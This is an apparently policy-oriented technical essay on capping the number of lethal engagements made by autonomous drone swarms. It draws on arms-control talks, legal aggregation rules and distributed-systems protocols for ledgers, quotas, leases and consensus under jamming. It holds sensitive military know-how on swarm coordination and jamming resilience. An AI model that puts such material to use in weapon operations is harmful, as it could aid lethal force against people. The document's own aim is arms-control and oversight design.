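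The United States and Russia both favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In March, US delegates refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Inspectors could check a log against a numerical limit but could hardly use it to test good faith. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control matters but that each state should choose its forms and methods. China backed making further rules within the convention by consensus. Türkiye said that references to control should not imply constant direct human control of a weapon. An action budget is compatible with that position because it lets a commander make decisions in batches. For at least the next two years, each state will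 decide for itself which platforms and planners to count together.

### Rules that already add small things up

International law and finance already have rules about when separate acts count as one. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is unlawful if its expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Britain, Germany, Italy and several other states declared when they joined that they judge this advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. This lets a commander justify a feint that gains nothing where it strikes.

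The same logic applies to the commander of a swarm. A state that treats sixty drones as one attack when it weighs the advantage can hardly treat them as sixty attacks when it adds up the harm or counts the engagements. The declarations don't specify how much the "whole" may include. Most lawyers accept that an entire war is too much, but the limit could still fall anywhere between one drone and a campaign.

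Counting separate acts together is more disputed in the law of self-defence. A state may use force after an "armed attack", and some governments, including Israel's, have argued that a series of small attacks can together amount to one. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice had too little information about cross-border incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica to say whether they amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States relied on a missile strike on a tanker and several other incidents that it blamed on Iran. The Court found that "even taken cumulatively" they did not seem to constitute an armed attack.

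Both phrases leave room for accumulation, but the Court didn't base a finding of armed attack on it in either case. Critics fear that the doctrine would let a state save up grievances and respond to them with one large attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations, accepts accumulation where the same originator, or originators acting in concert, carried out related incidents that together reached the necessary scale. If a force has a limit for each operation, the other side may still see five operations of thirty engagements, each within its limit, as one attack of 150.

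US banking rules are more exact. Banks must report cash transactions above a threshold, long set at $10,000. If a customer deposits $6,000 at each of two branches on the same business day, and the bank knows that both deposits are for the same person, it must treat them as one deposit of $12,000. The rule doesn't add deposits made on different business days, so a separate law makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, whatever the amounts, days or banks. Only the law on splitting requires proof of bad intent.

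The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how large a position a trader may hold in certain futures, and it decides which positions to count together mainly by who controls the trading. Traders must add together the accounts whose trading they control and, with exceptions, those in which they own 10% or more. People who trade under an agreement, even an implied one, count as a single trader. A company that owns several trading firms can avoid adding their positions together if the firms have no knowledge of one another's trading decisions and develop their trading systems independently.

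### A test for counting together

These rules suggest a test that a commander can apply before launch. Two platforms or planners are counted together if they act in the same window and share either control or a purpose.

Two platforms or planners share control when one person or one piece of software can start, stop or redirect both. They share a purpose when their orders, or an understanding between their commanders, direct them at the same targets or the same effect in the same place. A purpose as broad as "winning the war" doesn't qualify, because everything would then count together. The window for counting them together stays open until a human with authority over both has reviewed what they did.

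Forces should be counted together if they share either control or a purpose. If the test required both, a commander with two planners could avoid it by giving each its own objective, and two allies could avoid it by agreeing on a target without a common commander. Intent to evade the limit shouldn't matter, because an accidental excess is just as large. As with the CFTC's exceptions, whoever wants separate counts should have to show that the forces are separate. Borderline cases will still need judgment.

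Two allied countries might each send 60 drones against the same column of 45 vehicles, each with a national limit of 30 engagements. Nobody commands both forces, but they share a purpose and a time window, so they belong in one count. Otherwise they could make 60 engagements while both governments reported full compliance. One country can place its drones under the other's commander for this target, or the two can agree before launch on a joint limit and on who may raise it. If the joint limit is 30, they can't stop the whole column without asking whoever may raise it, and the allies may well prefer to choose 45 openly.

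If neither ally knew that the other was coming, neither can be expected to have counted the other's engagements, just as a bank doesn't have to add up deposits it doesn't know are related. The rule can still require both to stop and combine their counts once they find out. The coalition's headquarters is responsible for preventing the excess, and it can assign areas or targets to one ally at a time without a live feed of every strike.

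Two planners that exchange no data, one directing group A and the other group B, belong in one count if the same brigade commander can halt both, because they share control. The lack of a data link is a technical problem for whoever divides the budget between them. If the planners instead belong to different brigades two hundred kilometres apart and have different targets, they share neither control nor purpose, so each can have its own limit under the theatre ceiling.

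That answer is a problem if both brigades bought the same program, because an opponent's decoy or one bad software update could set off both planners within minutes of each other. The CFTC has a rule for accounts that follow substantially identical strategies, but it applies only where one person holds or controls positions in several of them, so two unrelated buyers of the same trading program would still count separately. A military rule would have to go further. Whoever can push an update to both planners arguably controls both, at least for that purpose, which would put every brigade that uses the vendor's program into one count. That would be unworkable as a day-to-day budget. A more practical rule would give each software version its own theatre-wide ceiling, set well above normal use but low enough that a shared fault would reach it.

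## Dividing one budget among many platforms

Once a commander has put groups A, B and C under one budget of 30 engagements, the force needs a way to prevent a thirty-first. A *right* is permission to make one engagement. A drone may fire only if it holds a right, and firing uses the right up. The force stays within its budget as long as the engagements already made plus the outstanding rights never exceed 30, because even if the drones used every outstanding right, the total would be at most 30. *Overshoot* is the amount by which a force exceeds its limit.

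Platforms that share a budget always need some coordination because, as Zhu and Wang put it, spending a unit in one partition removes an option from another. But the platforms can coordinate before the links fail. Zhu and Wang's protocol for software agents uses what they call the classical answer, which is to allocate each unit to a single holder in advance. The designs below differ mainly in when the rights to spend units change hands and how many messages that takes.

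### A single ledger that approves each engagement

The simplest design keeps all 30 rights in one ledger, on one computer.

1. A drone that has found a target sends the ledger a numbered request for a right.
2. The ledger adds the engagements made to the rights outstanding. If the sum is below 30, it records one more right as reserved and then sends the grant. Otherwise it refuses.
3. The drone fires and reports, and the ledger changes the right from reserved to spent.
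4. A drone that decides not to fire returns its right, and the ledger makes it available again.

The second step comes from databases. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes a system that lets a sales clerk discuss an order with a customer without blocking everyone else's access to the stock record. The system sets aside the quantity the order might need and checks each new request against the worst possible outcome of the unfinished orders. In O'Neil's example, a warehouse has 100 items and one order reserves 50. A second order asks for 50 on condition that at least 20 remain. The system refuses it, because nothing would remain if both orders went through, but grants a later request for 20.

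An engagement ledger must likewise count every outstanding right as if it had been used. If the limit is 30, and drones have made 18 engagements and hold 5 more rights, the true total could already be 23, so the ledger can grant only 7 more. This also solves the problem of the lost reply, after which a planner could give a silent drone's engagement to another drone. The silent drone's right stays reserved until someone establishes that it did not fire. O'Neil compares this to a company that puts the money for one foreign deal into a special account. If a hurricane cuts off the foreign office, the company cannot use that money but carries on with the rest.

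The ledger must also record each reservation before it sends the grant, which is an option in O'Neil's method. A ledger that restarted without a record of its last grant would issue the same right twice.

Each engagement takes three messages, and the drone has to wait for two of them before it fires. A drone out of contact with the ledger therefore can't engage, and if the ledger is destroyed, no drone can. A force can keep several copies of the ledger, but these must then agree on every deduction from the budget. O'Neil's method is still useful in such systems. *Orthrus* (2025) uses it to process transactions concurrently across copies of a database, even when some machines send false messages.

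### Fixed quotas

A *quota* is a part of the budget that its holder can use without asking permission. Before launch, the commander gives each of the three groups 10 engagement rights, and each group refuses an eleventh engagement. The quotas add up to 30, so the fleet stays within its budget even if the groups exchange no messages. The twenty drones in each group still have to share its 10 rights, perhaps through a small ledger on one of them.

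Quotas become more wasteful as the commander divides the budget more finely. Suppose again that each drone has a 30% chance of finding a target, independently of the others. The force finds 18 targets on average. A group finds 6 on average and needs more than its 10 rights less than 2% of the time, so group quotas block almost no shots. If the commander instead gives thirty named drones one right each, only about 9 of them find a target. Drones without rights find the other 9 targets and are not allowed to fire.

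Targets are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose that group A meets 17 vehicles, B meets 10 and C meets 3. The budget of 30 would cover all 30 targets, but A stops after 10 and C uses only 3 of its 10, so the force makes 23 engagements. C's 7 unused engagements are *stranded budget*, permitted actions that nobody can use because their holder is lost, cut off or idle.

Internet companies have the same problem with network traffic. In *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (2007), Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues describe a provider that wants to limit a service to 100 megabits per second (Mbps) across ten sites. If each site allows 100 Mbps, the total can reach 1,000, but if each allows 10, the service can use its full allowance only when traffic is evenly split across the sites. In one test, they divided a 5 Mbps limit into fixed, equal portions for ten web servers across North America.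 When demand moved to four of the servers, the service could use at most 2 Mbps because the other six could not pass on their unused capacity.

### Quotas that holders can transfer

C could give its 7 spare rights to A, but if a message goes missing halfway through, both groups might hold the same rights. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) prevents this by requiring the giver to reduce its own limit before telling the receiver to raise its limit.

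In one military example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base promises to keep 50, each can send away 30 without consulting the other. A base that wants to send more has to wait until the other base has raised its own minimum and said so.

For a transfer from C to A, the steps are:

1. A asks C for 7 rights. C may refuse or offer fewer.
2. C cuts its own quota by 7 and records the cut.
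3. C tells A to add 7.
4. A adds 7 when the message arrives.

| Moment | A holds | B holds | C holds | Engagements made | Made plus held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 0 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 30 |
| C has cut its quota, message on its way | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 23 |
| The message arrives | 7 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 30 |
| The message is lost | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 23 |
| Wrong order: A adds first, and its message telling C to cut is lost | 7 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 37 |

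If the sender subtracts the 7 rights from its own budget before it sends the message, and the receiver adds them only when the message arrives, a lost message leaves those rights unusable but cannot create extra ones. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina proved that the constraint holds at all times without assuming anything about whether or when messages arrive. Messages can also arrive out of order, because each one only adds or subtracts an amount.

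The proof assumes that A acts on each message only once. If C hears nothing back, it can't tell whether A received the 7 rights, so it can't safely take them back. If C sends the message again and A received both copies, A will add 14 rights instead of 7. C therefore has to number its transfers so that A can ignore repeats.

A later design avoids the problem by sending running totals. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas et al., 2015) describes a counter that several database copies can reduce independently without taking it below a floor. In one example, the counter starts at 40 with a floor of 10, which leaves 30 units to spend, as in the drone force. Each copy keeps a table of the total spending rights that each copy has given to each other copy. A copy's current rights are what it started with, plus what it received, minus what it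 gave away and spent.

If C gives A 4 rights and later 3 more, the entry for transfers from C to A goes from 4 to 7. Only C may raise that entry, and A keeps the largest number it has seen. A repeated message therefore changes nothing, and if the message carrying the 4 is lost, the message carrying the 7 still gives A the full total. Group B can also pass C's entry on to A when C and A have no direct link. This is probably the better of the two designs for a jammed force, although its messages are slightly longer.

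#### When to give rights away

Neither design specifies when a group should give up rights. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest that a site should ask for more as it nears its limit, offer some when it has plenty, and wait a while if others keep refusing. One of their formulas splits the slack evenly. If C and A had 7 rights between them, A would get only 3 or 4, even though C needs none.

When two sites ask each other for slack at the same moment, they can also end up with limits that handling the requests one after the other would not produce. In one example, simultaneous requests leave the sites with limits of 43 and 57, while sequential handling would have given either 40.5 and 59.5 or 44 and 56. The limits add up to 100 in every case, so engineers can rely on the total but can't always predict how it will be divided.

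Software can transfer rights between groups without the human decision that a refill requires, because a transfer leaves the total at 30. However, the transfer relies on a forecast that C will not need its rights. If the enemy reaches C ten minutes later, C will have none left, so a commander might require each group to keep two or three. A transfer also lets A make 17 engagements in one place, so a government worried about the local effect needs a separate ceiling on each group.

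With this arrangement, most engagements need no messages between groups. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina compared their protocol with two-phase commit, in which a site locks the other site's record, checks the total and then tells both to go ahead. They calculated, but did not measure on a running system, that two computers could process 563 small transactions per second under their protocol when no limits had to move, compared with 308 under two-phase commit. For a drone force, it matters more that two-phase commit can leave a site waiting indefinitely for a partner that has failed.

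### Leases that lapse

A group that is shot down or jammed can't transfer its quota, but a quota can be issued as a *lease*, which lapses at a set time unless the ledger renews it. The idea comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which used it to let computers keep local copies of files. A server promised not to change a file for, say, ten seconds without approval from the computer holding the lease. If that computer crashed, the server waited out the ten seconds and then made the change.

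Waiting works only if the two clocks roughly agree. Suppose the ledger leases C its remaining 7 rights at 12:00 for 20 minutes, and C's clock may differ from the ledger's by up to 30 seconds. If C's clock is 30 seconds slow, C may fire until 12:20:30 by the ledger's clock, so the ledger must wait until then. If each clock may be 30 seconds off the true time, they could differ by a minute, and the ledger must wait until 12:21:00.

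Gray and Cheriton have the holder apply the safety margin, so C would stop at 12:19:30 by its own clock and the ledger could act at 12:20:00. They also subtract the time the grant takes to arrive, which is very short on an office network but could be minutes under jamming. If the grant gives only a duration of 20 minutes and reaches C three minutes late, C will stop three minutes late. The grant should give the end time, or C should count from when it sent its request, which is always before the grant was issued.

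Unlike reading a file, making an engagement uses up a right, so when an engagement lease expires, the ledger also has to account for the rights already used. At 12:20:30 it is certain that C will not fire again under the lease, but the ledger may not include every engagement C has made. Suppose C last reported at noon, with 3 engagements made, and has fired 4 more times since. If the ledger now gives all 7 of C's apparently unused rights to A, and both A and B use everything they hold, the force will make 34 engagements.

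The ledger can therefore safely reissue C's rights no earlier than 12:20:30, and only those that C did not spend. A final count from C would show how many remain, as would a ground crew that recovers C's drones and counts the munitions on board. Without such evidence, the ledger can reissue none of the 7 rights until a human reviews the operation. Zhu and Wang's protocol similarly combines advance allocation with obligations to settle the outcome afterwards.

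Even so, a lease is better than a permanent quota. If C's quota never lapsed, it could still fire after hours of silence, so even an accurate count from C would soon be out of date. The ledger can also reduce the number of rights in doubt by leasing fewer at a time. If C never holds more than 2 unspent rights, at most 2 are uncertain when it falls silent.

Short leases free rights sooner but need more renewals. On the file server Gray and Cheriton studied, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of its level without leases. Total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Those figures depend on how often programs read files. If each renewal takes a request and a grant, three groups need 18 messages an hour to renew every 20 minutes and 360 to renew every minute. The larger problem with a one-minute lease is that a minute of jamming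 would leave C unable to engage. The commander decides how long a cut-off group should be able to continue, and the length of the lease puts that decision into effect.

Gray and Cheriton's server could recover from a crash by waiting out the longest lease it had granted. A ledger of engagements can't recover this way and needs a permanent record, because spent rights stay spent however long it waits. Leases also assume reliable clocks, and they don't protect against a holder that deliberately ignores the end time.

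### Force, group and drone

These designs can be layered in a hierarchy, where the force ledger allocates rights to groups and each group allocates its rights to drones. No level may allocate more rights than it holds, and each allocation is deducted from the giver's account. A group's engagements plus its outstanding rights therefore never exceed the rights it received, and the totals for the groups plus the force's own reserve never exceed 30.

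The commander can also hold some rights back. Suppose the commander gives each group 6 rights and keeps 12 in the force ledger. Against the same 17, 10 and 3 targets, A and B use their 6 each and then draw all 12 from the reserve, while C uses 3. The force makes 27 engagements instead of 23, and only 3 rights are stranded. But A and B now need a working link to the force ledger during the fight, and if the ledger is lost before they draw on it, all 12 reserve rights are stranded.

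The hierarchy also helps when radio links are jammed. Drones flying close together are more likely to reach one another than a headquarters many kilometres behind them, so most requests can stay within the group. If each grant includes its issuer's name, as in Zhu and Wang's scheme for software agents, the reviewing officer can also trace any engagement back through the group to the force.

### Limiting the pace

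A budget of 30 engagements would still allow a force to make them all in one minute. A *token bucket* limits the pace. The bucket starts with a fixed number of tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate until it is full. Each action takes a token, and when the bucket is empty, the software refuses further actions.

Suppose the bucket holds 5 tokens and gains one every two minutes. The force can make 5 engagements at once but needs at least 50 minutes to make all 30. An officer who takes one minute to review each engagement can keep up. However, the bucket keeps refilling and would allow as many as 125 engagements in four hours, so the force still needs the fixed budget too.

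Sharing one bucket between machines is harder than sharing a budget. Raghavan and colleagues have each site measure its own traffic and send the measurement several times a second to a few randomly chosen sites, so that each site gradually builds an estimate of total demand. In one version, global random drop, every site then drops the same fraction of its traffic, enough to bring the total down to the limit. If total demand is 15 Mbps and the limit is 10 Mbps, each site drops a third. In the other version, flow proportional share, each site sets its own limit based on its number of active connections.

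The second version kept traffic close to a 50 Mbps limit with as many as 490 limiters, while the first failed beyond about 50. On the ten web servers, flow proportional share delivered the full 5 Mbps after demand moved to four of them, but it occasionally went over the limit. Neither version gives sites actual rights to part of the limit. Each site acts on an estimate that may be out of date, so nothing guarantees that the total stays within the limit. Raghavan and colleagues point out that if N limiters all lost contact with one another, traffic could reach N times the limit. Their remedy is for each site to fall back towards a fixed quota, an equal share of the limit, as its peers disappear.

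Sending estimates also uses bandwidth, even when no platform acts. Raghavan and colleagues put the total for 490 limiters at 1.4 Mbps, less than 3% of the traffic limit, but they appear to have confused bytes with bits. Each limiter sends a 48-byte update to three sites 20 times a second, which takes 23 kbps, the figure they give at the start of the paper. For 490 limiters, that comes to about 11 Mbps, more than a fifth of the limit. Sixty drones sending updates at that rate would use about 1.4 Mbps, though a force that engaged once every two minutes could send them far less often.

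A small, brief excess usually does little harm on a network. A force could share its limit on the pace of engagements this way and enforce the total of 30 with a ledger or quotas, so that stale information can't cause overshoot.

### Caps on each drone beneath the shared budget

With a shared budget B and a cap of c on each of N platforms, the force can make at most B or N × c engagements, whichever is smaller. If the budget is 30 and the cap is two, a faulty platform can use at most two engagements, leaving at least 28 for the others. Even if every platform finds a target at once, the shared budget limits the force to 30 engagements.

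The cap also limits the damage if the shared budget fails. If a software error made the ledger grant every request, a cap of one engagement per drone would still limit the sixty drones to 60 engagements, instead of the 120 their munitions allow. This protection fails if a single fault can disable both checks. The code that counts a drone's own engagements should therefore be separate from the code that handles rights, and should preferably run in the part that physically releases the weapon.

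A tight cap can also leave part of the budget unused. Suppose A receives 7 rights from C and needs all 17, but has lost eight drones before they could fire. With a cap of one, its remaining twelve drones can make only 12 engagements, so 5 rights go unused. A cap of two would avoid this, but would allow each faulty drone up to one extra engagement.

The example force could reasonably combine a force-level reserve, leased quotas for the groups, transfers recorded as running totals, and a cap of two on each platform. Most engagements would then need messages only within a group. A smaller force with reliable links could use a single ledger and avoid most of this complexity.

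| Design | Messages per engagement | Possible overshoot | Stranded budget | When a node is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ledger | 2 before firing, 1 after | None, if the ledger records each grant before sending it | Rights reserved for drones that fall silent | A lost drone ties up its reserved right. If the ledger is lost, all engagements stop |
| Fixed quotas | None between groups | None | Whatever a holder doesn't need (7 of 30 in the example) | Its unspent rights are lost, and the other groups continue |
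| Transferable quotas | None, plus 2 for each transfer | None, if repeated messages count only once | Little while links work. A lost message strands the amount sent until a later one gets through | Same as fixed quotas, except for rights already given away |
| Leased quotas | None, plus 2 for each renewal | None, if clocks stay within the allowance and the ledger reissues only rights it can show are unspent | A silent holder's rights, at least until the lease ends | The ledger can recover rights after the lease ends, but only with evidence that they are unspent |
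| Hierarchy with a reserve | 3 within the group, plus 2 for each draw on the reserve | None | Unspent group quotas (3 of 30 in the example) | A group stops if its own ledger is lost. If the force ledger is lost, groups continue with what they hold |
| Shared pace limit based on estimates | None, but constant background updates | Small while connected, up to N times the limit if all lose contact and don't fall back to equal shares | Unused shares after a fallback | The others continue on estimates that may be out of date |
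| Cap on each platform, added to any of these | None | Can't prevent overshoot of the budget, but holds the total to N × c | Rights that the surviving platforms may not use | The other caps still work |

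## What a shared budget demands of the radio links

Every method described so far for sharing a budget holds the force to 30 engagements while its radios work, and most still do when the radios fail. The methods differ in which drones can still fire after a failure, because a drone that already holds a right needs no message, while one that draws on a ledger has to ask and wait for an answer.

### One right left and no link

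Suppose a force limited to 30 engagements has made 29, and groups A and B both have that figure on record when a jammer cuts every link between them. A commander would like the count to be exact, so that a request is granted if the force has made fewer than 30 engagements and refused otherwise. The commander would also like it to be available, so that every drone that asks gets an answer without waiting for the jamming to end. No design can guarantee both while the links are down.

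1. If only A finds a target, an exact count has to let A fire, because the force has made 29 engagements.
2. If only B finds a target, the count has to let B fire for the same reason.
3. If both find targets, A has received nothing from B, so its records are the same as in the case where it was alone, and it fires. B's records also look as if it were alone, so B fires too, and the total reaches 31.

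Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved the general version, known as the CAP theorem (for consistency, availability and partition tolerance). In their proof, someone changes a stored value in one half of a divided network, and someone else then reads the old value in the other half. The result holds even if answers can take any length of time, as long as they eventually arrive. A system that behaves like a single copy may therefore have to delay operations until the links return. This trade-off was already known in the 1970s, according to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015).

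Clocks help a little. Without them, a machine cannot tell a lost message from a late one, and Gilbert and Lynch showed that an always-available system then cannot guarantee exact answers even when every message gets through. With clocks, if messages either arrive within a known time or never arrive, a drone can wait one round trip for a reply and, if none comes, treat its count as out of date. The count can then be exact while the links work, but this cannot be guaranteed while they are down. Once the links return, the machines can reconcile their records within a set time. That is often good enough for a web page, but a force could exceed its engagement limit during an outage and find out only afterward.

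A single ledger gives up availability, since a drone that cannot reach it has to hold fire. Quotas avoid this problem by dividing the force's limit of 30 engagements into rights held by each group. Group A can then check whether it holds a right without knowing how many engagements drones elsewhere have made. However, group B must refuse a target if A holds the last right.

A group cut off by jamming can keep using a fixed or transferable quota until its rights run out, however long the jamming lasts. A leased quota works the same way, except that it also ends when the lease does. A group cannot use rights in a central reserve that it cannot reach. Jamming can also split a group internally, and if its twenty drones share their rights through one small ledger, any drone that loses contact with the ledger cannot use them. Only rights held by individual drones avoid this problem completely.

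### When one machine goes silent

Machines that keep copies of a ledger have to agree on one value, such as which platform gets the last right, a problem computer scientists call *consensus*. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) showed that if the machines have no clocks and one of them may stop without warning, no method can guarantee that the others ever reach a decision, even on a network that eventually delivers every message.

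When one machine goes silent, the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is only slow. They may wait for it forever, or go ahead and later find that it made the opposite decision. Fischer and colleagues prove that some order of message delivery can always keep both outcomes open for one more step, and so indefinitely. They describe a "window of vulnerability" in agreement methods, a period in which the delay of a single machine can hold up all the rest.

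The theorem rules out a guarantee that a system will never get stuck, but it does not predict how often a real one would. Fischer and colleagues pointed to ways around it, including more realistic assumptions about timing and methods that finish with probability 1. A ledger's designer must still choose which failure to accept when a copy stops responding. If a grant is delayed, the force misses a target, but if the same right is granted twice, the force breaks its limit, so the copies should wait.

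### Firing on an old count

A fleet can exceed a shared limit of 30 engagements if each drone receives the running total and may fire whenever its latest figure is below 30. Suppose 29 of the sixty drones have made one engagement each and all sixty still carry at least one munition. An armoured column appears, and every drone has a count of 29, passes the check and fires. The force ends at 89 engagements, 59 over the limit, although the count was correct when each drone read it.

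A lower threshold cannot fix this. If sixty members can check the count at once, any threshold that allows a first engagement could allow sixty, which exceeds the limit of 30. A safety margin works only when few members can act at once. If three group ledgers each approved one engagement and then waited for the other two to confirm that they had recorded it, refusing every request from a count of 28 onwards would keep the total within 30. But the ledgers cannot confirm anything without working links, so the original problem remains.

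The worst case is sixty drones acting in the same instant. More often, the overshoot will be roughly the number of engagements the force begins while reports are on their way, so it grows with the pace of the fighting. At ten engagements a minute, with reports arriving 30 seconds late, the overshoot is about five.

Kinsler, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Agent swarms*, modelled how fast such information decays in a swarm that transmits as little as possible. Their equations and simulations track each drone's estimate of where the others are, which it needs to aim its transmissions. The estimate loses accuracy at a steady rate and regains it when messages arrive. If two drones have equally good links and no chance of finding each other by luck, the accuracy in their equation settles at 1 minus the ratio of the loss rate to the rate at which perfectly aimed messages would get through. If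 that second rate is ten times the loss rate, accuracy settles at 90%, and if it is twice the loss rate, at 50%. If the two rates are equal, accuracy falls to zero, because drones that have lost track of one another can no longer aim the messages that would correct the error.

In the same model, a drone gains no information by transmitting and makes itself easier to find. Each drone is therefore safest if it stays silent and listens, but the swarm fails if they all do this. Reporting to a shared count also makes a drone easier to find, so a force that relies on these reports has to make them compulsory. Software that minimises the risk to each drone would otherwise tend to omit them.

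### What copies of the ledger cost

If a force keeps several copies of its ledger, in case the enemy destroys one, it has to set a *quorum*, the number of copies that must agree before a spend is valid. With five copies, the quorum is three. Any two sets of three share at least one copy, which has a record of the earlier spend, so two drones cannot both get the last right. The ledger survives the loss of any two copies. The University of Maryland course notes *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (Castro and Liskov)* give the general rule that surviving f failures takes 2f + 1 copies.

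Copies protect against destruction much better than against jamming. Suppose groups A and B carry two copies each and group C carries one. If jamming separates the groups, none has the three copies it needs to fire, even though all five are intact. If A carries all five, only A can still fire.

The arithmetic gets harder if a member may send false or conflicting messages, through malfunction or capture. This is a *Byzantine fault*. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why f such members require at least 3f + 1 copies:

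1. With n copies, f faulty ones may never answer, so the ledger has to proceed after n − f answers.
2. The silent copies may be honest but slow, in which case f of the answers received may be false.
3. The honest answers, at least n − 2f of them, must outnumber the f false ones, so n has to be greater than 3f.

One false member therefore takes four copies, and two take seven.

In Castro and Liskov's method, one copy acts as the primary. It gives each request a number and sends both to the other n − 1 copies. Each of those tells every other copy what it received, so a faulty primary cannot get different copies to accept different numbers. When a copy has enough matching messages, it tells all the others that it is ready, and it carries out the request once enough copies have said they are ready. The three steps take (n − 1), (n − 1)² and n(n − 1) messages, for a total of 2n(n − 1).

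Four copies exchange 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 messages per decision. If all sixty drones kept a copy, they would exchange 59 + 3,481 + 3,540 = 7,080. Radio can reduce this because one transmission may reach every listener. With n copies, the same three steps take 2n transmissions, or 8 for four copies and 120 for sixty, provided that no receiver misses one.

There is no good reason to involve all sixty drones. Castro and Liskov note that copies beyond 3f + 1 add traffic without adding protection. Their method also assumes that copies fail independently, so they suggest running different software on each. Identical drones do not meet that assumption, since a single flaw could affect all four copies at once.

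With this method, delayed messages can hold up a decision but cannot make honest copies of the ledger accept two conflicting ones. A jammer could therefore stop the ledger from granting rights, but could not make it grant more than the thirty in the budget.

### How long a drone can wait

Castro and Liskov's protected file service ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one, but that test involved no jamming. A rough calculation gives a better idea of the delay by radio. It assumes that the copies take turns on one channel and that each message takes 20 milliseconds.

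| Who keeps the count | Messages between copies per decision | Time if each message reaches one copy | Time if each message reaches all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ledger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five copies, quorum of three | 8 | 0.16 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Four copies, one possibly false | 24 | 0.48 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| All sixty drones, up to 19 possibly false | 7,080 | 2 minutes 22 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

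The drone's request and the reply add to this. A vehicle crossing a 100-metre gap between two woods at 36 km/h is in the open for ten seconds. A ledger with four or five copies can return a decision in that time, but one with sixty copies that contact one another individually cannot. If the force needed thirty separate decisions, the sixty copies would exchange 212,400 messages over about 71 minutes. Castro and Liskov's method can handle waiting requests in batches, which would sharply reduce both figures in a massed attack.

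Lost messages add more delay than the extra copies do. If the channel loses half of all messages, a request and its answer both get through only one time in four. A drone that tries again every half second would need eleven tries, or five and a half seconds, for a 95% chance of an answer. That takes more than half of its ten seconds before the copies have exchanged anything. If the channel loses one message in ten, two tries are enough for the same chance.

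A drone could also request the right earlier, when it first detects an object, and return it if the object turns out to be a tractor. The delay then overlaps with identification, but the drone holds a right that other drones may need. Rights that a drone receives before take-off involve no delay.

### What is known about links in Ukraine

Public figures for jamming are surprisingly poor, given how many drones both sides fly. None of the accounts of Ukrainian and Russian drones cited so far gives the share of messages between drones that get through. The best evidence is indirect, in that Ukrainian units probably would not have switched to fibre-optic drones on such a scale if their radio links had been reliable.

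*Drone Swarms Go to War*, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that a human operator using Swarmer's software can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, as part of a design that avoids enemy interference. The usual group of three drones includes two bombers, which can each carry up to 25 small bombs. The drones use each bomber's distance to the target, battery level and remaining munitions to work out when it should attack. They continue until they recognise that the target has been destroyed.

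After an operator sends one order, up to fifty bombs are available to carry it out before anyone can be sure that the operator's next message will arrive. If the operator's computer held the ledger, a drone might wait up to a minute for an answer, while the vehicle in the example is in the open for only ten seconds. The budget for such a group therefore has to be sent with the order as a quota, or the drones have to keep the ledger among themselves.

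The once-a-minute figure is a design choice rather than a measurement of jamming, and it applies to the operator's link, not the links between drones. Swarmer built the software to manage up to 690 drones, far more than it had tested at the time of the report. If 690 drones each kept a copy of one ledger under a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, each decision would take about 950,000 messages.

### How much jamming coordination can absorb

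Control engineers have asked how much interruption a system can take before it stops working. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2013) analyzes a single machine that receives commands over a link an attacker interrupts. The machine's actuators act on the most recent command they received, and the paper identifies interruptions under which the machine remains stable. Its successor, *Towards Stabilization of Distributed Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017), does the same for systems made of several parts. Holding the last command is a reasonable way to steer through a short gap, but the force reached 89 because it held the last count.

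Senejohnny, Tesi and De Persis (2016), in *A Jamming-resilient Algorithm for Self-triggered Network Coordination*, studied networks in which an attacker can jam each link separately. They make no assumption about the pattern of jamming. They only limit how often it can start and how much of the time it can last, on average, with some allowance for bursts. For example, the limits might allow, in any period of T seconds:

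- at most 1 + T/120 new interruptions
- at most 60 + T/2 seconds of jamming in total.

In ten minutes, the attacker could then interrupt the link six times and block it for a total of six minutes. When a link works, its two ends exchange values and set the time of the next exchange. When it is jammed, they stop adjusting their values and try again after a short fixed interval.

These limits bound how long the link can stay silent. Each interruption silences the link for its own length plus at most one retry interval, because a retry may fail just before the jamming stops. One more interruption may already be under way when the period starts. If the drones retry every 5 seconds, a silence of T seconds is possible only if T is at most 60 + T/2 + 5 × (2 + T/120), so the longest silence is about 153 seconds, even though the jammer can block the link for half of the time.

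If the drones retry only once a minute, the same calculation gives T ≤ 180 + T, which is true for any T, so a jammer within the same limits might block every attempt. Frequent retries are the easiest defence against such a jammer, but they conflict with the need to stay hidden that Kinsler and colleagues describe.

The calculation assumes limits on how often and how long an enemy can jam the links. Senejohnny and colleagues argue that spreading the signal, filtering and encoding reduce both in practice. A strong jammer that is close enough and never switches off would still exceed these limits, and the calculation would then give no guarantee. The drones must also detect that a link is jammed before they can switch to retrying.

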